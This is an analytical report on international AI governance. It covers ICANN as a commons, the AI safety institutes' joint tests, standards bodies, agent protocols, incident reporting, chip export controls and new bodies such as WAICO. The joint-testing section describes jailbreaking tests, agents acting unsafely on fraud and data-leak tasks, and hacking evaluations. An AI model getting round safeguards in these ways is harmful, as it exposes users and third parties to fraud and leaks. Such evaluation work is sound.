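Two of the answers are open to question. Chips are in the lower group, although the proposal by Trager and colleagues relied on chip exports to pressure uncertified countries, and Trager worked on both papers. The two positions are compatible if the few countries that control the supply can act without a worldwide body. Privacy is also in the lower group, but the EU's effect on the WHOIS directory of domain owners shows how far one jurisdiction's privacy law can reach. If states do not make privacy rules together, the largest markets may in effect make them for everyone.

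A larger difficulty is that common rules can benefit the world without benefiting a particular government. Lancieri's *AI regulation* examines how countries and companies use regulation strategically to protect their own interests. Common rules could reduce regulatory arbitrage, but a country that attracts companies through lax regulation has a reason to reject them.

Companies may push governments the other way. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a post on an international law blog, describes how differences between European, American and Chinese rules raise compliance costs, leave legal liability uncertain and add to pressure to store data locally. A powerful state might therefore accept common test methods to help its exporters. This argument is weaker for rules that would slow its own developers.

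*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national regulation with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership of governments and companies led by the United States and its allies. The aim is to assure governments that nobody is training an advanced model in secret or without safeguards. American leadership gives Washington a clearer reason to take part than the other plans do, but it would also make China suspicious of the whole arrangement.

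### ICANN as a commons

Economists have long worried that people may destroy fisheries, pastures and other shared resources that are hard to fence off, because each user gains by taking more. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied communities that had avoided this without private ownership or state control and identified eight principles that their institutions had in common. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), a paper mainly about AI inside companies, presented ICANN as a successful example of these principles at a global scale.

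One of the principles is that penalties should start small and grow with repeated offences. Lobster fishers in Maine, another of Harré's examples, first give a warning, then interfere with the intruder's traps, then destroy gear, and finally shut the person out of the fishing ground.

Harré uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, to show why this works. Two prisoners each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both betray each other. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve two years instead of one.

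Suppose a rule now adds λk years to the sentence of a prisoner who betrays, where k is the number of that prisoner's earlier betrayals and λ is the severity of the rule. If the partner cooperates, a prisoner serves λk years for betraying, instead of zero, and one year for cooperating. If the partner betrays, the prisoner serves 2 + λk years for betraying and three for cooperating. Once λk is greater than 1, cooperation gives the shorter sentence in both cases. If λ is 0.4, that happens after three earlier betrayals.

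The calculation assumes that someone can impose the extra years. The closest equivalent for states among these proposals is the loss of trade under the certification plan. For a country with a large enough economy, that loss may never exceed the gain from breaking the rules.

Harré finds five of the eight principles in ICANN: clear boundaries, participation by those affected, monitoring, graduated sanctions, and organisation at several levels. Organisation at several levels fits well because national registries, regional registries and policy groups each handle their own affairs within a common system. Monitoring fits too, because ICANN publishes its work and outside teams review it.

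The other three principles fit less well. Harré defines the boundaries by ICANN's formal groups, but Ostrom's principle also covers who may use a resource. AFRINIC has been unable to enforce its rule that African addresses should serve African networks. Most internet users take no part in making ICANN's rules, though businesses and engineers do. Harré's example of graduated sanctions is the community's power to pressure ICANN's board and finally remove it, but in Ostrom's communities penalties fall mostly on users who take too much. The power to remove the board was also still untested in 2022.

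Harré does not apply the other three principles to ICANN. One requires quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, and ICANN's independent reviews are neither. Another requires outside authorities to respect a community's right to govern itself. The United States did so in 2016, but Mauritian courts have repeatedly overruled AFRINIC's management.

The comparison also fits some internet resources better than others. IPv4 addresses are scarce, like fish in a lake, but the root zone does not run out however many people consult it. In AI, chips are scarce like addresses, while copying a model's weights leaves the original intact.

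In Harré's account of the IANA transition, ICANN's community adapted after the US government withdrew. The account begins after the government had decided to give up its role, so it does not explain why a powerful state would do so.

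## 2023 to 2026: shared technical work on AI testing, standards and agent protocols

While researchers were designing international institutions for AI, governments and companies began some shared technical work without a treaty. Government institutes test models together, committees write standards for managing AI, and software companies agree on protocols that let AI agents use one another's services.

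The IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", helps in judging this work. Rough consensus means answering objections instead of counting votes, and running code means that programmers have built working software from the draft. A protocol can reach the IETF's highest status only if at least two independent versions of the software work together.

### A network of government institutes

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States announced public institutes that would test advanced AI models, and other countries followed. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an international network of these institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

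Membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was by selection. Italy and Germany had signed its founding statement and were possible members, but in September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was absent, although it had attended the first AI summit in Britain a year earlier.

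Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have no binding duties. The network's 2024 mission statement describes a forum whose members "plan" to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, often with the qualification "as appropriate". A government could leave by no longer attending, and its institute could keep testing models.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two leading members had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. Britain's institute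 became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member.

### The joint tests

The first joint test, in October and November 2024, showed why institutes need to agree on methods. American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same set of school mathematics problems. The Singaporean team measured 89.9% correct answers, while the British and American teams measured about 95% and 96%. The three teams then compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final number. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of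 AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The teams also measured how well the model answered questions about a text, including some that the text could not answer. The American team, which had spent more effort on its instructions to the model, scored 82.7, against 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The scores measure what the model can do with different amounts of help, so a law that set a limit on test scores would also have to specify the instructions.

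Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Nine members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with published weights, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgements.

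The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by at most 10 to 15 percentage points, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. The human checkers noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, because a blunt refusal would be impolite. A tester who read only English would have missed much of this, so sharing the work helped. But Vij and colleagues used a single run for each language and few human checkers, so the differences between languages are only rough estimates.

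The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. In one part, two models acting as agents attempted about 1,500 tasks in nine languages that involved fraud or a risk of leaking sensitive information. They behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The rate for the best combination of model and risk was 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of conversations, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much harder agents are to make safe. The two models that judged the agents disagreed with human checkers in 23% and 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), discusses each language except English separately.

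In the other part, the British, Australian and EU teams tested two models on hacking tasks. Letting an agent process 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes. The teams also found that faults in the test computers had affected 13 to 40% of the failed tasks. Such faults could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether AI agents could do routine work without leaking data, according to a summary published alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

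### The first shared guidance

At the San Diego meeting, the members agreed on eight general points, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, testers should decide what they are measuring before they start and explain their methods so others can repeat the work. The members left five questions open, including how much testers should publish when the details could help someone misuse a model.

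The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document advises outside testers on choosing existing tests, running them and finding errors. It covers tests that software can grade, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Members planned to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

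The guidance builds mainly on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the United States had a large influence on it, although no American institute was listed as a participant in the second or third joint test.

By the IETF's standard, the first joint test is the network's best work. Three teams separately built the same test, found that their results differed, and corrected the software until the results matched. But only invited governments could take part, and a company can release a model without passing any of the network's tests. The institutes also worked mostly with models whose weights anyone could download, so the tests did not require them to agree with a company, or with each other, about access to an unreleased model.

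### Standards for managing AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical technology, the IEC, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote, and both the American and Chinese bodies take part. Companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation has to adopt a policy, name the people responsible, assess risks, check its own work and correct faults. An independent auditor can then certify it, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic all have certificates. Certification is voluntary, although some business customers ask for it. It confirms that a company has a system for managing risk but does not establish that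 a particular model is safe.

The EU needed something more specific for its AI Act, which will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). It asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write standards that turn the Act's legal duties into technical instructions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to prove its compliance in some other way.

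The work was late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced an exceptional fast procedure. National members comment and vote on a draft, and if they vote in favour, it can skip the final vote. Any comments then wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This is almost the opposite of rough consensus, which requires objections to be addressed before a standard is adopted.

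The first result was EN 18286, a standard for the systems companies use to control the quality of high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es, a website for Spanish engineers, described it as the first harmonised AI standard in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

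Outsiders cannot easily learn who wrote it. In a letter to campaigners against corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants in the drafting committee came from industry, and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards, which need industry's knowledge. The committee had more than 200 registered experts, but the Commission had no official figures on whom they represented. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recorded that the Commission also refused to release the committee's minutes to the public "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons".

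The campaigners wanted the committee to follow the same transparency rules as the Commission's own expert groups. In correspondence with the Commission, the European Ombudsman treated their complaint as significant because these standards form part of EU law and can affect people's rights. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026. The public sees much less of the committee's drafting than of the IETF's, although the committee's standards have far more legal effect.

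### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting publicly on an AI system's limits. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for organisations to report how they follow the code. They answer 39 open questions, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is voluntary. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles, which excludes companies based in China. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 24 reports by late November 2025. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American ones seven. German and Canadian organisations wrote two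 apiece, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had a single report each. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the first-round total as 25.

Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all reported. But three of the 24 reporting organisations had fewer than ten employees, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the industry takes part.

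Bogen and colleagues read the reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the system. They found that writing a report helped some companies coordinate their own risk management. But the reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and 13 described the whole company while 10 mixed company policy with details of particular models. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's model. It was also unclear who should read the reports and what readers should do with them, and the system needed a better way to verify what organisations reported.

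A fixed format would make comparison easier, though it might deter small companies or those that do not train models. Participating companies interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to score the reports. Scores would give a company with weak practices a reason not to submit a report, and no G7 government could fine it for that. The OECD has since published a second version of the questions, open to a wider range of organisations, and planned to review the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

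Seven governments negotiated the code in consultation with others, and it contains nothing a programmer could run or test. DENIC, Germany's domain registry, observes in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* that the process has close ties to the OECD but none to the Indian, African or Chinese initiatives on AI. Many participants in the process said EU legislation had shaped their policies, according to the OECD analysis that Hersey describes, so binding law may explain some of the practices in these voluntary reports.

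### How one AI agent calls another

The closest parallel to internet protocols is in the software that connects AI agents. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent requests a price from the agent of a supplier whose website is supplier.example. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), with a second protocol for the last step, the exchange works roughly as follows.

1. *Finding.* The purchasing agent gets the supplier's domain name from its owner or from a directory. It looks up the name in the DNS, as a browser would, and fetches a file called an agent card from a standard location on the site. The card lists what the supplier's agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in.

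2. *Identifying.* A security certificate shows that the site really belongs to whoever controls supplier.example. The purchasing agent then presents a token, a digital pass that it received when its owner logged in or approved the connection. The two companies now know which accounts are communicating, but they do not know whether either agent is reliable.

3. *Calling.* The purchasing agent sends its request as an ordinary encrypted web message. The supplier's agent returns a price, asks for more details, or reports that it is still working.

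4. *Using a tool.* To find the price, the supplier's agent needs its company's stock database. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it asks the database's server for a list of tools, with a description of each. The AI model chooses one, the software sends the call, and the server returns the data.

The shared root zone is used in step 1, and private companies control almost everything else. A supplier could refuse all outside agents without violating either protocol.

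### Who governs the agent protocols

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 so developers would not have to write a separate connector for each combination of model and service. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block inside the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

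Companies pay to join the new foundation, and the largest contributors have seats on its board, which controls the budget and admits new projects. A small group of maintainers, not the board, decides on changes to the protocol. Anyone may propose a change in public, but the group's leaders can veto it. Most maintainers work for AI or cloud companies.

Google published A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A steering committee of large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, directs its development. Anyone can read, use or copy both protocols for free.

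Both protocols easily meet the standard of running code, since many companies' products use them, but they are further from rough consensus. MCP's maintainers can overrule an objection that an IETF working group would have to answer. This lets them change the protocol quickly, but gives less protection to users whose interests differ from those of the big companies.

### Domain names and the IETF's work on AI

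Domain names identify the parties in most of these arrangements. MCP's official registry lists servers under reversed domain names, such as com.example/weather, and publishers must prove they control the domain. ICANN's policies and the national rules for country-code domains therefore already affect who can publish a trusted AI service, although neither covers AI.

Some companies expect agents to need their own domain names. In ICANN's 2026 round of new top-level domains, 13 applicants applied for .agent. Only one can succeed, and at ICANN's standard fee the 13 applications would cost nearly $3 million in total. An applicant that represents an established community can get priority. Otherwise, ICANN can hold an auction. The winner could require proof of identity from everyone who registers a name, but an agent works equally well under .com or .br, so the winner would have no power over agents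 that use other domains.

Engineers have sent the IETF many drafts on how agents should find each other. One, from engineers at Deutsche Telekom and the DNS company Infoblox, proposes publishing agents' details in DNS records. Anyone may submit a draft, so the drafts show interest in the subject but do not show agreement.

The IETF has gone further on automated programs that visit websites, where one working group is designing a way for a program to sign its requests with a secret key. The operator publishes the matching public key on its own domain, so websites can check who sent a request. Engineers at Google and at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, wrote early drafts. Working software exists, and OpenAI's agent already signs its requests this way.

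A second group, formed in 2025, is working on a way for website owners to state whether AI companies may use their content. Owners have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to keep out. The file can name a particular visitor, but it has no standard way to let a search engine index a page while refusing the page's use for AI training. The group planned to finish by August 2025 and missed that date.

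The format is simple, but the participants disagree about what the categories should cover. Search engines now write AI answers from the pages they index, so publishers want to refuse some uses that search companies regard as ordinary search, and testing can't settle that dispute. Even a finished standard would only let publishers state a preference, as robots.txt does, and companies could ignore it unless a court or a law required them to respect it.

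### Reporting incidents across borders

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, such as a wrong medical decision or a leak of private data. Countries could learn from each other's incidents if they recorded them in the same way and shared the records. They have made more progress on recording incidents in the same way than on sharing the records.

A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database with volunteer editors. The database has collected cases since 2020, and anyone may submit one. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles from many countries. Neither can easily detect an incident that no journalist or user has described. In February 2025 the OECD also published a common format for reporting incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it. Governments can use the format in their own laws,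 but the OECD cannot require them to.

AI companies hold the most sensitive information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and threats to them. The arrangement crosses borders easily because its members operate internationally, but it is closed to outsiders and the members decide what to share.

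Governments have stronger powers within their own territory. The EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents, and in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission can act on the answers in Europe, but a regulator in Kenya or Brazil has no general right to see them.

A stronger system would require governments to notify each other about AI incidents, as they must for aircraft crashes. Under rules attached to the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes has to notify the countries that registered, designed and built it. Outside the EU, governments have no comparable general duty for AI.

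Since 1999 the cybersecurity programme CVE has given a number to each publicly known software flaw, so that people in different countries can be sure they are discussing the same one. Companies adopted the numbers without a legal duty. But MITRE, a non-profit, runs the list under contract to the United States government, and in April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before officials extended it. A shared list of AI incidents that depended on one government would have the same weakness as the IANA functions had before 2016.

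### What leaving would cost

| Arrangement | Rough consensus | Running code | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' joint tests | Among ten invited members | Yes, shared testing software | Loss of other members' methods and language skills |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National bodies vote | None | Loss of customers who ask for a certificate |
| European AI standards | National bodies vote, and some comments can wait | None | Having to prove compliance with EU law another way |
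| Hiroshima reports | G7 governments negotiated the code | None | Some bad publicity |
| MCP and A2A | Maintainers or a company committee decide | Yes, in many products | Having to build separate connections |
| IETF work on web content and bots | Required, but slow on AI preferences | Yes, for signed requests | Websites may block unidentified visitors |
| Incident databases and formats | Mostly experts and volunteers decide | Databases are working | Very little |

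Companies lead the work on agent protocols and the Frontier Model Forum, and they supply much of the expertise for the European and ISO standards. Governments lead the joint tests and set up the Hiroshima reporting process, although companies decide what to write in their reports.

Companies have two reasons to keep using shared standards. European standards matter because the EU can keep a non-compliant product out of its market. MCP and A2A matter because other people's software uses them, which is also why networks stay with the common DNS root. But leaving an agent protocol is easier than leaving the root, because two roots could give conflicting answers for the same name, while an agent can support several protocols at once and programmers can write software that translates between them. A company could therefore move its customers from MCP to a rival protocol gradually, without cutting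 them off from the services they already used.

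## 2022 to 2026: national AI controls and competing international bodies

Governments decide whether a company may buy chips, train a model or sell one, and joining a testing network or adopting a common protocol does not give a company that permission. Since 2022, the largest governments have made rules for different stages. The United States controls chips, the European Union regulates models and their uses, and China licenses AI services offered to its public. Some of these rules also bind people in other countries.

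### American control over chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, produced weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 BIS extended the controls to those chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had allowed.

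Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so American law has to cover chips that may never enter the United States. The "foreign direct product" rule covers a chip made abroad if the factory used certain American technology or software, as nearly every advanced factory does. The restriction still applies when the chip's owner resells it. BIS can fine companies that do business in the United States, and it can cut an offender off from future supplies.

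A Chinese company could still rent chips in another country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will be in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) explained that data centres in third countries should not become a way around the existing restrictions.

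Access counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

American chip controls can apply even when none of the businesses involved is American. Suppose a Malaysian company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm, which Malaysian law may permit. Under the American rules, the subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent, and 1,000 chips exceed the limit. A supplier that knows about the plan needs an American licence to sell the Malaysian company the chips. If the company bought them earlier for another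 purpose, changing their use also requires a licence. Splitting the chips between two sites does not avoid the requirement if the sites work as one system. A data centre that already provides this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence.

The new rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

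### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted two finished models, Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that both were now under export controls. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the government had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic took both models offline, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were American.

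The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's approach as volatile and damaging to global safety and governance. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing.

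The June restrictions also undermined the American government's policy, begun in July 2025, of promoting packages of American chips, models and software to its allies. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that officials who could abruptly withdraw the best models from all foreigners no longer took that programme seriously. At the G7 summit in France that month, Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*, from a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, described a risk that access to American AI would become a privilege.

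The November chip rule formally abolished the Biden administration's export category for model weights, which was a general control on model exports. However, Lutnick's letter showed how quickly the United States can still restrict a particular model.

### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when a company abroad runs a system whose output people use in the EU. Foreign developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, usually have to appoint a representative in the EU.

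On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

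Other duties took effect on the same day. According to DENIC's summary, chatbots must tell users they are not human, and AI-generated content must carry labels that software can read. The EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months.

Europe's power abroad depends on companies wanting to sell there, as it did when European privacy law changed ICANN's directory of domain owners. A company can give up the European market rather than comply. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, published in 2025, withheld them from companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products built with them by others.

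China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical document from 2024, providers are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. Prohibited content includes fraud, discrimination and material that undermines the political system. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

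The Chinese rules exempt companies that use AI only internally. The regulator enforces them against foreign providers mainly through its power to have noncompliant services blocked. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights and a Kenyan company runs them in Nairobi, the Kenyan service doesn't need to register in China.

### Programmes for AI sovereignty

Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", which usually means having data centres, models or skilled staff under their own control, so that a foreign company or government cannot cut them off. India approved a programme worth about $1.2 billion in March 2024 to subsidise computing power and fund Indian models. In June 2026 the United Arab Emirates put its work on AI and data under a new authority that reports to the prime minister. DENIC notes that African governments want to develop AI as well as use it, but half of the continent's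 170 data centres are in Egypt, South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya.

These programmes seldom reach beyond a country's own borders, and they still depend on foreign suppliers. A government with its own data centre can decide who uses it, but most of the best chips are under American export control. Models are easier to secure, because a government that has downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the developer later withdraws them. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) connected the June restrictions with growing frustration abroad over American technology and the American government. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said several firms were turning to Chinese models, or combining them with American ones, where American models were less accessible or affordable.

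### The new international bodies

Governments created or expanded several international arrangements for AI in 2026. The table draws on Tanner and colleagues and DENIC for the first four arrangements, and on press reports for the Paris Call and the US-China talks.

| Arrangement | Members | Powers | Place for non-state groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publishes reports without policy recommendations | Experts serve as individuals |
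| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | Holds discussions | Companies, civil society, academics and engineers take part |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 38 states by the end of August | Coordinates policy, standards and training | No role in decisions |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by the end of June, including the EU | Issues non-binding declarations, and the US funds projects | Companies cooperate on projects |
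| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Records voluntary promises | Companies sign alongside governments |
| US-China talks | Two governments | Exchange views and information on incidents | None announced |

### The UN's panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members from more than 2,600 applicants, by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel. Its first report, published on 1 July 2026, describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may not get it in time. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

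Delegates discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. If these rankings are typical, a body in which only governments decide will probably give safety less attention than one that also includes researchers and civil society. But it is easier for researchers to put safety first when their countries already have AI.

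The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke in favour of adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The Trump administration objects to UN governance in general, not only to particular rules. Its 2025 action plan treated AI regulation as a bureaucratic burden on innovation, and DENIC reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology director, condemned the UN dialogue in similar terms. The administration's position also serves American companies, which lead the industry and would lose the most from common limits. The administration does accept some international work, since the United States belongs to the network of institutes that test models together.

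### The treaty signed in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Ten of the 29 countries were African. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, including 13 African countries, Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and Iran. Some experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues dismissed WAICO as an exercise in appearances with few African participants, but the list doesn't support the claim about African participation. Western states have not joined, and India isn't on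 the list.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the WAICO treaty article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, training people, and aligning strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists would let it inspect a data centre or penalise a member.

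The treaty creates a Secretariat and a Council of all member states. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. Two thirds of all members must be present. If all 29 founders had ratified and 20 attended, 14 votes would be enough. China would have no veto, but it could have a great deal of influence through hosting the headquarters and probably through funding. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so at the start two states could hold a valid meeting, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone.

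Companies and individuals cannot become members of WAICO, but they may give it money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. Only states and intergovernmental organisations can be observers, so an African software association could at best ask its own government to speak for it. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, launched the same month, does include company executives. They sit with heads of state and UN officials on a body of about 44 people, but DENIC points out that civil society has no seat.

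### China's case for a UN-centred order

In June 2026 the Chinese government published a white paper that called the UN the main channel for governing AI. At the opening of Shanghai's AI conference on 17 July, President Xi Jinping warned against AI monopolies and presented WAICO as a response to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Under its treaty, WAICO's principles include respect for the UN Charter and state sovereignty.

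Working through the UN suits China, because only governments vote there and many developing countries share its objections to American export controls. But ten days after the Geneva Dialogue opened, China also set up a separate organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. Chinese officials present WAICO as support for the UN, but it also gives China a forum without the United States, where Chinese standards could become the usual choice.

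The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a plan that Xi had proposed in 2023. Xinhua also quoted his remark that "Every nation needs a seat at the table" but left out his next sentence. In that sentence, which DENIC published, he said that the Global Dialogue, the UN's own forum, had already built that table.

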